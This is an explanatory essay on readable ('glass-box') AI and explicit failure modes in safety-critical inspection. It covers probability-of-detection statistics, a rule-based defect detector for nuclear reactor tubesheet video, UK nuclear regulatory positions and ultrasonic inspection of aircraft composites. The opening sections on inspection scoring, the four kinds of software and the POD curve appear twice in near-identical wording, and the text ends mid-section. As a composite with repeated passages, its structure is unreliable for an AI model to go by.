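# Glass-box AI and explicit failure modes in safety-critical inspection

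## How inspections are scored and what a glass-box system adds

Non-destructive testing (NDT) means examining a part for flaws without damaging it. An inspector sends ultrasound or X-rays into the part, induces electric currents in its surface (eddy-current testing) or films it. Someone then searches the recorded signals or images for cracks, pores and other flaws. Nuclear plants, aircraft and warships depend on this work. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses the term "safety-critical" for systems whose failure can harm people or the environment, and nuclear plants and aircraft are standard examples.

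*Integrating AI in NDE* (Pérez, Ardic and colleagues, 2024) describes three grades of operator. A Level 1 operator takes measurements under supervision, a Level 2 operator interprets them and makes decisions, and a Level 3 operator chooses the method, designs the inspection and is responsible for the whole process. AI that screens inspection data takes over part of the Level 2 work.

Most inspection data contain no flaws, and the two possible errors have very different consequences. If the inspector reports a flaw that isn't there, someone loses time rechecking the part. If the inspector misses a real flaw, the part goes back into service, and the flaw may not be discovered until the part fails. An operator therefore cannot learn the miss rate from ordinary work and has to measure it beforehand, on specimens whose flaw locations are independently known (the ground truth).

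*Guidebook for the Design and Analysis of a NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) explains how NASA engineers plan for missed flaws. Analysts take the largest flaw that most qualified inspectors might miss, assume it is at the worst place and angle in the part, and calculate how long the part will last. If the detection figure is too optimistic, the calculated lifetime will be too long.

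### One crack, four kinds of software

Take an X-ray image of a weld between two plates, with a crack about 40 microns deep (roughly half the width of a hair).

A glass-box model makes decisions in steps that a person can read and follow directly. For the weld, it might measure every dark line in the image and flag any line that is longer than 2 mm and has more than a set contrast against its surroundings. If it misses the crack, the inspector can see that this was because the line measured 1.8 mm. People can then debate whether 2 mm was a sensible limit.

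A black-box model, usually a neural network, is trained by adjusting a very large number of internal weights to fit labelled examples. For the same patch of weld, it might output a score of 0.31, below a threshold of 0.5, and no one can trace that score back to readable steps. A plant that accepts such a model is relying on its test results.

Developers can add an after-the-fact explanation to the black box, using a separate method to account for its output. For images, this is usually a heatmap, which colours the regions said to have driven the output. The heatmap may not help the inspector, and it may not be faithful to what the network actually used. For example, it can highlight a crack when the network was responding to the edge of the weld bead beside it.

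The remaining design is a system with explicit failure modes. Its developers list the known ways it can fail and show them to the operator, either in advance or when one may apply. Any of the other designs can include such a list. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (Xia, Meeker and colleagues, 2026) provides some realistic entries for weld X-rays. A tight crack can lose all its contrast if it tilts a few degrees relative to the beam. A shallow crack that shows up easily in thin metal disappears in thick metal, and an irregular bead surface camouflages the smallest cracks. The readers in that study were human, so a network would need its own list from its own tests.

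Proponents of glass-box systems expect inspectors to catch more of the software's errors, auditors to be able to trace decisions afterwards, and users to trust the output only when trust is warranted. These are claims about what people will do, and a trial can refute any of them. A trial can test error-spotting by planting wrong outputs among right ones and counting how many the inspectors correct. It can test traceability by checking whether an auditor given the record reaches the same verdict. It can test trust by comparing how often inspectors accept right outputs with how often they accept wrong ones. If a glass-box system raises both rates, it has increased over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong output when one could have known better.

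A glass-box model delivers traceability almost by construction. Better detection doesn't follow from that, since a perfectly readable rule can be a bad rule.

The National Academies report still supports some access to the basis for a decision, because machine-learned components can pick up accidental patterns in their training data. One system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. The report calls for explanation methods that let engineers check which inputs or image regions drove a prediction. It also concludes that current components fall short of safety-critical standards because they rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events, which are what inspectors look for.

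That argument is about engineers validating a model before it goes into use. It doesn't show that inspectors reviewing images will find more cracks if they can see the model's explanation. According to the same report, some assumptions cannot be checked before deployment, notably those about how well a system recognises unfamiliar inputs. If so, no list of failure modes is complete when the system is first deployed.

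### Hits, misses and the POD curve

A hit is a report of a real flaw, a miss is a failure to report one, and a false call is a report of a flaw that doesn't exist. The probability of detection (POD) is the chance that an inspection finds a flaw of a given size, and a POD curve plots that chance against size. Bertenshaw's *Report from the Aerospace Workshop on Technique Validation and Standards* traces the idea to Ward Rummel's work in the US aerospace industry in 1972. POD then spread to the nuclear and energy industries over the next two decades.

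Xia and colleagues show how such a curve comes about. They simulated 105 weld cracks, with up to three in an image, and had five inspectors read the whole set twice, about a week apart. Their statistical model gives every reading a threshold, the crack depth that the reader would only just detect. If the thresholds follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

POD(x) = Φ((x − μ)/σ)

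where x is the crack's depth and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They estimated μ at 33.4 microns, the depth at which readers find half the cracks. The spread has four components:

- 14.85 microns from differences between cracks of the same depth
- 4.12 from differences between inspectors
- 2.09 from one reading to the next
- 0.78 from particular pairings of crack and inspector

Variances add, so the overall σ is the square root of the sum of the squares, about 15.6 microns. With these estimates, the formula gives the 40-micron crack a POD of about 66%. The POD reaches 90% at a crack depth of about 53 microns.

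That last size is called a90. Because any trial uses a limited number of flaws, engineers usually quote the more cautious a90/95, the size at which the lower 95% confidence bound on the POD reaches 90%. This 90/95 criterion is the usual requirement in aerospace. It also suits comparisons between people and software. *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019) scored human and machine inspectors by hits and misses because finding a flaw in noisy welds depends on recognising a pattern, not only on a signal crossing a threshold.

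Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* compares a 90 per cent detection rate with the US target for commercial aircraft of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. An inspection that misses one flaw in ten contributes only a factor of ten towards that target, so design and maintenance have to supply the rest.

A POD curve is also an average, and can mislead badly. *MIL-HDBK-1823A* (2009), the US Department of Defense handbook on measuring inspection capability, gives an example in which an analyst pools data from four dissimilar disks. The pooled curve has an a90/95 of 132 thousandths of an inch (about 3.4 mm) and describes none of the four. I think this is the best argument for explicit failure modes, because an operator would want to know about the separate conditions that an average hides.

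## How inspections are scored and what a glass-box system adds

Non-destructive testing (NDT) examines a part for flaws without damaging it. An inspector sends ultrasound or X-rays into the part, induces electric currents in its surface (eddy-current testing) or films it with a camera. Someone then searches the recorded signals or images for cracks, pores and other flaws. Nuclear plants, aircraft and warships depend on this work. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses the term "safety-critical" for systems whose failure can harm people or the environment, and reactors and aircraft are standard examples.

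*Integrating AI in NDE* (Pérez, Ardic and colleagues, 2024) describes three grades of inspection operator. A Level 1 operator takes measurements under supervision, a Level 2 operator interprets them and makes decisions, and a Level 3 operator chooses the method, designs the inspection and is responsible for the whole inspection chain. AI that screens inspection data takes over part of the Level 2 work.

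Most of the data contain no flaw, and the two possible errors have very different consequences. If the inspector reports a flaw that isn't there, somebody loses some time rechecking the part. If the inspector misses a real one, the part goes back into service, and the flaw may be discovered only when the part fails. So an operator cannot learn the miss rate from ordinary work and has to measure it beforehand, on specimens where the true flaw locations are independently known (the ground truth).

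*Guidebook for the Design and Analysis of a NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) describes how NASA plans for flaws that inspectors miss. Analysts take the largest flaw that most qualified inspectors might miss, assume it sits in the part at the worst place and angle, and calculate how long the part will last. If the detection figure is too optimistic, the calculated lifetime will be too long.

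### One crack, four kinds of software

Take an X-ray image of a weld between two plates, with a crack about 40 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) deep.

A glass-box model has decision steps that a person can read and follow directly. For the weld, it might measure every dark line in the image and flag any line that is longer than 2 mm and exceeds a set contrast with its surroundings. If it misses the crack, the inspector can look up the reason, for example that the line measured 1.8 mm. People can then debate whether 2 mm was a sensible limit.

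A black-box model, usually a neural network, fits a very large number of internal weights to labelled examples. For the same patch of weld, it might output a score of 0.31, below a threshold of 0.5, and no one can trace that score back to readable steps. A plant that accepts such a model does so based on its test results.

Developers can add an after-the-fact explanation to the black box, an account of its output produced by a separate method. For images, this is usually a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the regions that supposedly drove the output. The heatmap may not help the inspector, and it may not be faithful, meaning that it may not show what the network actually used. For example, it can highlight a crack when the network was responding to the edge of the weld bead beside it.

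The developers of a system with explicit failure modes list the ways it goes wrong and show them to the operator, either in advance or when one may apply. Both glass-box and black-box models can have such a list. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (Xia, Meeker and colleagues, 2026) provides some realistic entries for weld X-rays. A tight crack can lose all its contrast if it tilts a few degrees relative to the beam. A shallow crack that shows up easily in thin metal disappears in thick metal, and an irregular bead surface camouflages the smallest cracks. The study used human inspectors, so a neural network would need to be tested separately to produce its own list.

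People who favour glass-box systems expect inspectors to spot more of the software's errors, auditors to be able to trace a decision afterwards, and users to trust the output only where it deserves trust. These are claims about what people will do, and a trial can refute any of them. Researchers can test error-spotting by planting wrong outputs among right ones and counting how many the inspectors correct. They can test traceability by giving an auditor the record and checking whether the auditor reaches the same verdict. To test trust, they can compare how often inspectors accept right and wrong outputs. If a glass-box system raises both rates, part of the effect is over-reliance, which means people accept a wrong output when they could have known better.

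A glass-box model delivers traceability almost by construction. Better detection doesn't follow from that, since a perfectly readable rule can be a bad rule.

Some access to the basis for a decision is still useful because, as the National Academies point out, machine-learned components can rely on accidental patterns in their training data. One system for telling bears from dogs treated background snow as evidence of a bear. The National Academies committee therefore wants explanation methods that let engineers check which inputs or image regions drove a prediction. It also concludes that current components fall short of safety-critical standards because they rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events, which are what inspections are meant to find.

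That argument concerns engineers who validate a model. It doesn't establish that inspectors will find more cracks in images when they can see the model's explanation. The committee adds that some of the assumptions are impossible to check before deployment, notably those about how well a system recognises unfamiliar inputs. If so, developers cannot know at deployment that their list of failure modes is complete.

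### Hits, misses and the POD curve

A hit is a report of a real flaw, a miss is a failure to report one, and a false call is a report of a flaw that doesn't exist. The probability of detection (POD) is the chance that an inspection finds a flaw of a given size, and a POD curve plots that chance against size. Bertenshaw, in *Report from the Aerospace Workshop on Technique Validation and Standards*, traces the idea to Ward Rummel's work in the US aerospace industry in 1972; the nuclear and energy industries took it up in the 1980s and 1990s.

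Xia and colleagues show how such a curve comes about. They simulated 105 weld cracks, with up to three in an image, and had five inspectors read the whole set twice, about a week apart. Their statistical model gives every reading a threshold, the crack depth that the reader would only just detect. If the thresholds follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

POD(x) = Φ((x − μ)/σ)

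where x is the crack's depth and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They estimated μ, the depth at which readers find half the cracks, at 33.4 microns. The spread has four components:

- 14.85 microns from differences between cracks of the same depth
- 4.12 from differences between inspectors
- 2.09 from one reading to the next
- 0.78 from particular pairings of crack and inspector

The overall σ is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 15.6 microns. With these estimates, the formula gives the 40-micron crack a POD of about 66%, and a crack must be about 53 microns deep to reach a POD of 90%.

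Engineers call that last size a90. Because any trial uses a limited number of flaws, they usually quote the more cautious a90/95, the size at which the lower 95% confidence bound on the POD reaches 90%. This is the 90/95 criterion, the usual requirement in aerospace. It is also used to compare people with software, as in *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019), which scores both by hits and misses. Finding a flaw in a noisy weld depends on recognising a pattern, not on signal strength alone.

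Detecting 90 per cent of flaws is not a high standard for aircraft inspection. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* compares this with the US requirement for commercial aircraft, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. An inspection that misses one flaw in ten contributes only a factor of ten towards meeting that requirement.

A POD curve is also an average, so it can mislead badly. *MIL-HDBK-1823A* (2009), the US Department of Defense handbook on measuring inspection capability, includes an example of wrongly pooling data from four dissimilar disks. The pooled curve has an a90/95 of 132 thousandths of an inch (about 3.4 mm) and describes none of the four. This is perhaps the best argument for explicit failure modes, because an average hides the differences between conditions that an operator would want to tell apart.

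Papers on machine learning often report balanced accuracy instead, which is the average of the share of flawed items that the model flags and the share of sound items that it passes. It exists because plain accuracy is misleading when flaws are rare. If 3 welds in 1,000 have cracks, software that never flags anything is 99.7% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss. Balanced accuracy doesn't account for flaw size, however, so a model can score well by finding large cracks that nobody would have missed.

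### What a run without misses proves

Suppose that an inspector faces n cracks of one size and finds them all. If the true POD is p and the trials are independent, a clean run has probability pⁿ. The 95% lower confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time. Setting pⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 29 the lower bound is 90.2%, but with n = 28 it is 89.9%, which is why 29 is so common in aerospace. *Data Points*, a column from the standards body ASTM, describes the resulting test for inspectors. An inspector passes by finding all 29 flaws, or by missing one and then finding all of 17 more. The second result, 45 out of 46, also puts the lower bound at 90%.

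The second chance makes the test slightly more lenient than its label. An inspector whose true POD is exactly 90% passes the first round 4.7% of the time, but passes the test overall 7.2% of the time. Even an inspector with a true POD of 98% fails to find all 29 flaws in the first round about 44% of the time.

The formula is a useful check on claims about AI. Finding ten out of ten flaws demonstrates a POD of only 74%, and a system would have to find 299 out of 299 to demonstrate 99%. ASTM stresses that the trials must also be independent and involve the same type and size of flaw. If software always returns the same output for the same image, running it 29 times on one image of a crack provides no more evidence than running it once. Similarly, 29 hits in flat plate don't show that a system can find cracks under a thick, uneven bead.

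Nuclear inspection relies less on counting. Bertenshaw describes the British practice of qualification, a formal process for showing that a procedure, its equipment and its personnel can find the required flaws. An independent body assesses a written technical case, then observes a limited number of blind trials, in which the inspector tests specimens without knowing their flaws. These flaws include worst-case defects. If nobody can read an AI model's steps, its qualification depends heavily on what the written case can contain.

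### Putting the AI and the person together

So far there has been one reader, a person or a program. In practice there are usually two, and the result depends heavily on what each one sees. Let s be the chance that the AI flags a crack and h the chance that the person recognises it when they look at it. We assume for now that their errors are independent.

If the person sees only the flagged data, they cannot catch a crack the AI misses, so the detection rate is s × h. With s = 0.95 and h = 0.90, that is 85.5%, which is worse than the person working alone. This arrangement saves labour, and its defenders can reply that a person with less to read will read better. They may be right, but h would have to rise to almost 95% to break even.

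If the AI and the person both read every weld and a flag from either one counts, a crack is missed only when both miss it. The detection rate is then 1 − (1 − s)(1 − h), or 99.5%. False calls combine in the same way. If the AI wrongly flags 10% of sound welds and the person 2%, double reading wrongly flags 11.8% of them, compared with 0.2% when the person sees only what the AI has flagged.

The 99.5% depends heavily on the AI and the person making independent errors. Let m be the chance that both miss the same crack. Double reading detects 1 − m, and the filtered arrangement detects s + h − 1 + m. If the errors are independent, m is 0.5%. At the other extreme, the person would also miss every crack the AI misses, and m is 5%.

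| Arrangement | Independent misses | AI's misses all shared by the person |
|---|---|---|
| Person sees only flagged data | 85.5% | 90% |
| Both read everything | 99.5% | 95% |

Out of 1,000 cracks, double reading lets 5 through in the good case and 50 in the bad one.

In the experiment by Xia and colleagues, results varied mainly because of differences between cracks, and much less because of differences between inspectors, so inspectors tended to miss the same cracks. They estimate that one inspector finds the 40-micron crack about 66% of the time. Two inspectors would find it 89% of the time if their misses were independent, but only about 73% when the model includes the difficulty they share.

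No AI took part, so applying this to a person and a network is an inference, but there is a physical reason to take it seriously. A second reader can make up for a lapse of attention, but when a crack lies at the wrong angle to the beam, the image has no contrast for anyone to find. The inspector then needs another exposure from a different direction, and an explicit failure mode could prompt them to take one. A heatmap on the original image could not supply the missing contrast, and looking at the AI's output before reading the image may make the inspector's errors more like the AI's.

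### Why most flags are false

*MIL-HDBK-1823A* gives an example of 10,000 parts, of which 30 have a defect. The inspection catches 90% of defective parts and correctly passes 90% of sound ones. It therefore flags 27 defective parts and 997 of the 9,970 sound ones. The flag rate, the share of parts marked for a person to review, is about 10%. Of the 1,024 flagged parts, 27 are defective, or 2.6%.

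Most flags are false because defects are rare, not because the detector is faulty. Sound parts outnumber defective ones by more than 300 to 1, so even a modest error rate on sound parts produces far more false flags than true ones. The handbook took its 0.3% defect rate from the prevalence of AIDS in the United States and notes that intrinsic material defects are much rarer. At one defective part in 10,000, the same detector would produce about 1,100 false flags for every true one. Reducing false calls helps greatly. If the detector passed 99.9% of sound parts, nearly three in four flags would be real at the handbook's defect rate. Running the same test twice helps much less than one might hope, because its errors repeat.

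In the handbook's example, the person reviewing the flags must dismiss about 37 false ones for each real crack. A value of h measured on a test set where half the images contain cracks may not hold under those conditions. A visible reason for each flag could help if it lets the inspector dismiss the false ones quickly, but it could equally make it easier to wrongly dismiss the real crack.

### Isolating the value of exposure

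Most obvious comparisons don't isolate what a glass-box system adds. A trial of a glass-box model against a neural network changes both the model's accuracy and its readability. Comparing inspectors with and without an AI tests the effect of the AI, regardless of what it shows them.

To isolate the effect of showing inspectors a model's decision basis and failure modes, a study would keep the model, its threshold and the flaws fixed and vary only what the inspectors see. One group would get the flags alone, and another would get the same flags with the decision basis. A third could get the flags with the failure modes, since either addition might work without the other. The specimens must have ground truth, and the study would measure the POD and false calls of the inspector and AI together. Display settings must also stay fixed. When Xia and colleagues let inspectors adjust the grey scale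 in early runs, the inspectors missed far more cracks and the team had to redo the test.

It is hard to collect enough AI errors to test whether a warning helps people catch the cracks the AI overlooked. A model that finds 95% of cracks misses about five in a set of 105, which is too few. To detect a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 80% with the usual statistical power, each group would need about 40 missed cracks, and so roughly 800 cracks in all unless the organisers deliberately add difficult ones. That would be prohibitively expensive with physical specimens. Xia and colleagues propose using simulated flaws to test both screening software and human inspectors, which would make a trial of this size feasible.

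## Written rules for reactor video: the calandria tubesheet inspections

Bruce Power, which runs a large nuclear plant in Ontario, has more than 1,000 videos of the inside of holes in its reactors, which have to be searched for damage. A team at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow has written software to do a first pass, which it presented at a conference in Chicago in 2025. Young, Zabalza and colleagues argue in *Knowledge-Driven Explainable AI for Automated Defect Detection in Nuclear Reactor Components* that nuclear work needs readable reasons because "every decision must be traceable and defensible". Their software decides by a short list of written rules, so it is close to a pure glass-box model.

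Bruce Power's reactors are CANDUs, a Canadian design. Each has a calandria, a large horizontal tank of heavy water with hundreds of tubes running through it from end to end. The thick plate at each end of the tank is called a tubesheet, and the holes in it that hold the tubes are called bores. When Bruce Power replaces the tubes during a refurbishment, engineers can film the bare bores. Each video is a 360-degree scan of a bore's inner surface, taken with a camera designed to withstand high radiation.

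The radiation still covers the footage with noise, makes the brightness fluctuate and gradually damages the camera. Specks of noise can look like small pits or hide real ones.

### From video to anomalies

The camera films 24 frames a second, and the recording equipment repeats frames to reach 60, so the software first deletes the repeats. It then reduces noise with a method that accounts for motion, and masks overexposed strips at the left and right of the picture.

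Next, it compares each frame with the average of the ten before it. If a pixel has brightness Iₜ in frame t, the difference in its usual form is

Dₜ = | Iₜ − (Iₜ₋₁ + … + Iₜ₋₁₀)/10 |

Sound metal should look much the same all the way round the bore, so the average is a running estimate of what sound metal looks like. A large D means something different has come into view.

The software keeps the pixels where D exceeds a fixed threshold, which turns the frame into white patches on black. The last step before the rules is a "morphological opening", in which the software removes a layer of pixels from the edge of every patch and then adds a layer back to whatever is left. Specks and thin threads vanish, while larger patches return to roughly their old shape. The team chose the threshold and the size of the layer by analysing past inspection data.

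The remaining patches are anomalies, and the software tests each one against six rules. It rejects an anomaly if:

- its area is too small
- its width is too small
- its average difference in brightness from the background is too low
- its maximum difference from the background is too low
- the brightness inside it varies too little for a real defect
- it lies outside the surface of the bore

Young and colleagues don't say how the six results combine, but their description implies that failing any one test is enough to reject a candidate. The software outlines the remaining candidates in red if they are wider than tall, blue if taller than wide, and green if their width and height are equal. Blue outlines deserve the most attention because the team considers vertical marks that run across the ridges and grooves in the bore's surface more likely to affect the component.

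### A gouge and a hairline crack

The table runs two anomalies through the rules. Both anomalies and all the limits are invented for illustration.

| Measurement | Minimum | Gouge | Hairline crack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area (pixels) | 60 | 240 | 270 |
| Width (pixels) | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Average difference (grey levels) | 12 | 28 | 22 |
| Maximum difference (grey levels) | 30 | 65 | 48 |
| Variance | 25 | 140 | 90 |
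| Position | On the bore | On the bore | On the bore |
| Result | | Kept | Rejected |

The crack is 90 pixels tall and covers more area than the gouge, but it is one pixel too narrow to meet the width rule. An engineer who later finds the crack can identify that rule as the reason it was missed.

If "width" means horizontal extent, as it does in the colour scheme, the rule also has a worrying bias against tall, thin marks, which are the ones that most concern the team. The same crack turned on its side would be 90 pixels wide and would pass. The actual limit may be low enough that this never matters. Still, anyone can spot the problem by reading the rules, without running the software, which is an advantage over a neural network.

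Written rules are also easier to repair. If the engineer lowers the minimum width to 3 pixels, the only change is that the software will also accept anomalies that are at least 3 but less than 4 pixels wide and pass the other five tests. A neural network would need retraining, which is harder to control. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), research by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's nuclear regulator, explains that retraining changes a model's behaviour on all inputs, including those it used to get right, and that nobody can predict the changes for any but the simplest models.

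### What the audit trail contains

The software stores its results in a knowledge graph, which is a database of items and the links between them. In one example, defect 1 is linked to frame 253, which is linked to a video labelled as the second pass of a particular bore. Each anomaly is also linked to the rules that contributed to its classification. An auditor can trace a defect in the final report back to the footage and the reasons for its classification.

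Young and colleagues store the anomalies that the software rejected as noise as well as those it kept. This may be the most useful part of the design, because an engineer worried about hairline cracks could retrieve every anomaly that failed only on width and was more than 50 pixels tall, then look at those frames.

According to the paper's abstract, the filtering considers persistence across several frames, but none of the six published rules covers it. Persistence would be a valuable test because a speck of radiation noise tends to last for a single frame, while a real defect stays in view for several. An auditor would need to know whether the software checks for it, since written rules provide traceability only if they match the code.

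A more serious limit is that the trail starts with the anomalies, so if a defect disappears during image processing, no rule tests it and the graph has no entry for it.

The ten-frame average can cause such a loss. Suppose that a defect differs from sound metal by c grey levels, and that it already covered the same pixel in k of the previous ten frames. Unless the software realigns the frames first, a step that Young and colleagues don't describe, the difference shrinks to

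D = c(1 − k/10)

With c = 40 and a threshold of 15, the pixel is no longer flagged once k reaches 7, after about 0.3 seconds. A scratch that runs in the direction of the camera's travel could cover the same pixels for much of the scan and show up only at its ends. One that ran all the way round the bore would have no ends, so it could be missed entirely. The average may also produce false calls just after a defect has passed, because it still includes the defect and makes the sound metal that follows look different.

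Several other failure modes follow from the design:

- The opening step erases a crack that is thinner than the layer it removes, before the width rule can apply.
- Noise can break a long crack into pieces, each of which then fails on area.
- A smooth, evenly dark pit can fail on variance.
- A fixed brightness threshold may not suit a dimmer video. The team lists different light levels as future work.
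- The noise reduction can blur a defect. The team traced earlier reports of blurring to non-standard rotation speeds and has seen none at the expected speeds, but it still plans to confirm that detection doesn't suffer.
- The masked strips could hide a defect, although engineers checked them and found that no relevant information was lost.

The broken crack and the smooth pit would leave a record of their rejection, but the others could leave none. An engineer who already knows where a crack is can replay the steps and find the image in which it disappeared, but nothing in the graph would prompt that check.

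### Fourteen videos

The team had no labelled ground truth, so it set the first limits from the sizes and brightnesses of defects that experts had seen in earlier inspections. The software then classified anomalies, the experts reviewed the results, and the team adjusted the limits over several rounds. The team also used written inspection reports to refine the limits. In a check of 14 videos, the software found every defect highlighted in those reports.

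If each video contained one defect and the 14 results were independent, the absence of misses would imply a POD of at least 0.05^(1/14), or about 81%, with 95% confidence. This estimate is generous because the reports had helped to set the limits, so the software was partly tested on its own training material. A proper bound would need new videos. The reports also contain only what a person noticed, so a defect that both the person and the software missed would not count as a miss. Young and colleagues don't give the number of defects or their sizes, which rules out a POD curve.

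The team reports no figure for false calls. It sensibly chose limits that would flag too much rather than too little, but dismissing the false calls could take engineers a lot of time. Five per video would mean about 5,000 across the collection, and fifty would mean about 50,000. Without a false-call figure, the team's claim that the software significantly reduces inspection time has little support.

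The team also didn't run a neural network on the same videos. Young and colleagues write that black-box systems excel at detecting anomalies and that hand-written systems have tended to be brittle, so their readable system may have missed some anomalies that a black box would have detected. They plan to build a labelled dataset and compare the two approaches. Their evidence so far supports the claim that an engineer can trace a decision, but it doesn't show that the software finds more defects than a black box would, or that engineers do better when they can see the reasons.

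### Does a nuclear regulator require traceable decisions?

British documents are a good test of the general claim about nuclear regulation, because the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has published an unusual amount on AI and has agreed joint principles with its Canadian and American counterparts. They do not determine what Bruce Power must do, since the Canadian regulator oversees it.

ONR's policy partly supports the Strathclyde team. ONR (2024) calls explainability and transparency prerequisites for credible safety claims, but asks for them in proportion to how much safety depends on the system. Where conventional measures also control the risk effectively, the company need only show that a failure of the AI could not cause harm. Where the AI performs a safety-critical function, ONR expects much more. In both cases it wants the company to understand and explain what happens if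 the AI fails. That requirement concerns explicit failure modes more than a reason for every flag.

The consequences of wrongly rejecting a crack in the tubesheet videos therefore depend on whether the engineers still watch the unflagged footage. If they do, they lose only a prompt to look at the crack, and ONR's policy would require little explanation even of a neural network. If they watch only the flagged frames, the crack may stay in the reactor, and the policy would require far more explanation.

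Adelard's research explains why opaque models are difficult to approve. The UK nuclear industry justifies safety software by showing that the developers followed excellent practice and by independently assessing the finished product. Both justifications are weaker for a trained model. Its behaviour comes from data, so nobody can trace a requirement to the part of the design that meets it, and independent assessment often amounts to testing the model from outside. Such tests prove little, because the number of possible images is enormous and the output can change so abruptly between similar images that a model that passes on two may fail on one between them. Adelard considers it very unlikely that testing alone could provide the necessary confidence, and concludes that an AI component cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software.

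The Strathclyde rules avoid part of this problem because a reviewer can check the code against them line by line. But there is no complete definition of a defect to check the rules themselves against. Adelard observes that if someone could state the right answer for every input, conventional software could do the job without AI. Written rules therefore still need testing on known defects, just as a neural network does.

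Adelard doesn't recommend excluding opaque models. It recommends justifying the whole system around them, using one or more of three arguments:

- The plant can tolerate the AI's failures.
- Other equipment or people will prevent a failure from causing harm.
- The AI reduces other risks by more than it adds.

Adelard doubts that after-the-fact explanations solve the problem. An explanation helps only if it is correct and the operator can understand it, and Adelard thinks current methods don't meet that standard. According to the American Nuclear Society article *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, participants in an exercise by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency also emphasised the surrounding system. They considered explainability generally important, but for high-stakes decisions they stressed defence in depth, meaning several independent barriers.

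Whether anyone would notice a failure also matters. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) gives a tool that only advises people a low risk rating for autonomy. A separate scale rates failures by their effect on safety and how easy they are to detect. An undetectable failure is rated medium instead of low if its effect is minor, and high instead of medium if its effect is significant. Adelard designed these scales for plant control systems, but they fit inspection well, since a missed crack gives no sign at the time. Readable rules make a miss easier to notice only if somebody reviews the rejections.

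ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a seven-month project in which regulators and companies worked through possible uses of AI before deployment. Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station proposed a system for sorting weld X-rays, which bears directly on the traceability claim. One machine-learning component would separate cleared films from those with defects, and another would classify the defects as acceptable or actionable. A radiographer would review every film with an actionable defect but only a sample of the cleared ones.

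In this arrangement, the person mostly sees what the AI has flagged. The target is a 90% probability of detection (POD) for actionable defects, at 95% confidence. At exactly 90%, one actionable defect in ten would not reach the radiographer for full review, and checking a 5% sample of the films not sent for review would catch only about one in twenty of those. The developers also trained and tested their models only on images of defects, so their tests cannot measure the false-call rate on sound welds.

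ONR nevertheless found no fundamental reason why the approach would be incompatible with existing regulation. At least in Britain, that is hard to reconcile with the view that every decision must be traceable. But ONR based the finding on limited information and says it isn't a formal regulatory position. It says approval would depend on the detailed design and the safeguards around it. It also acknowledges that researchers haven't yet found suitable ways to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, although it sees signs that the right system design may be enough in some applications.

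Readable rules would probably make the safety case easier to write, particularly if engineers relied heavily on the software. ONR's advice on operators puts more emphasis on limits. It suggests operators should understand broadly how the system works, what it is for and how it fails, and that clear explanations and visible uncertainty help them trust it to the right degree. None of this has yet been tested by a real application. ONR (2026) says an independent team will make any future regulatory decision, and it plans to review after a year how the two uses have developed.

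## Rule-based and neural analysis of aircraft composites

Bruce Power's reactor videos had no ground truth, but aircraft manufacturers can build test panels with flaws in known places. Developers of aircraft inspection software have therefore been able to count its misses and false calls.

Manufacturers must inspect the whole of each carbon-fibre composite wing and fuselage skin with ultrasound before it goes into an aircraft. The composite consists of thin layers (plies) of carbon fibre set in plastic. Lindgren (2023), in *Aviation-Based Nondestructive Evaluation Data Analytics*, gives two common grounds for rejecting a skin: a delamination (a gap where plies have come apart) more than a quarter of an inch (6.35 mm) across, and porosity (small gas bubbles) above 2%. Lindgren works at the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which has spent two decades developing software to help inspectors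 read data from such inspections.

### What an ultrasonic scan shows

A probe sends a short pulse of sound into the panel and records the echoes. In a sound panel there are two main ones, from the front surface and from the back wall. An A-scan is a graph of echo strength against time at one position of the probe. The sound travels to a reflector and back, so

depth = speed × time / 2

Sound travels through this material at roughly 3 mm per microsecond, so the back-wall echo in a 9 mm panel arrives about 6 microseconds after the front one. A delamination 3 mm down sends back an echo after 2 microseconds and weakens the back-wall echo by blocking much of the sound. Porosity produces a less distinct signal. The bubbles scatter the sound, and inspectors usually recognise them by a weaker back-wall echo.

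A B-scan puts a line of A-scans side by side to make a cross-section of the panel. A C-scan maps the panel from above. Each pixel shows either the strength of the strongest echo within a chosen time window, called a gate, or that echo's arrival time. The gate has to exclude echoes from the front and back surfaces, which would otherwise mask all others, but it can also exclude echoes from a flaw very close to either surface.

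Inspectors normally start with the C-scan and open the B-scans wherever something looks wrong. *Human machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis* (Tunukovic, 2025) reports that a robot takes about 40 minutes to scan the wing cover of a midsize airliner. A person then needs about another 40 minutes to read the data if the part is sound, and an extra hour or more if it isn't.

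### From echoes to calls

*Design and Demonstration of Automated Data Analysis Algorithms for Ultrasonic Inspection* (Welter, Aldrin and Forsyth, 2016) describes AFRL-sponsored software that uses written rules to do the first reading. Its steps closely follow those of a human inspector. Inspectors refer to a suspicious feature as an "indication" and to reporting one as "making a call."

The software starts with a reference panel. The back-wall echo must be well above the noise (for example, by 20 decibels, or ten times the amplitude), and the software must find the panel's known defects. It then uses the front-surface echo to locate the edges of the part. A strip about 6 mm wide along each edge serves as a buffer, because unreliable back-wall echoes there cause false calls.

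Next, the software estimates the depth of the back wall at every point, without being told how thick the part is. A defect can hide the back wall, so the software fills in the missing depth from the surrounding area.

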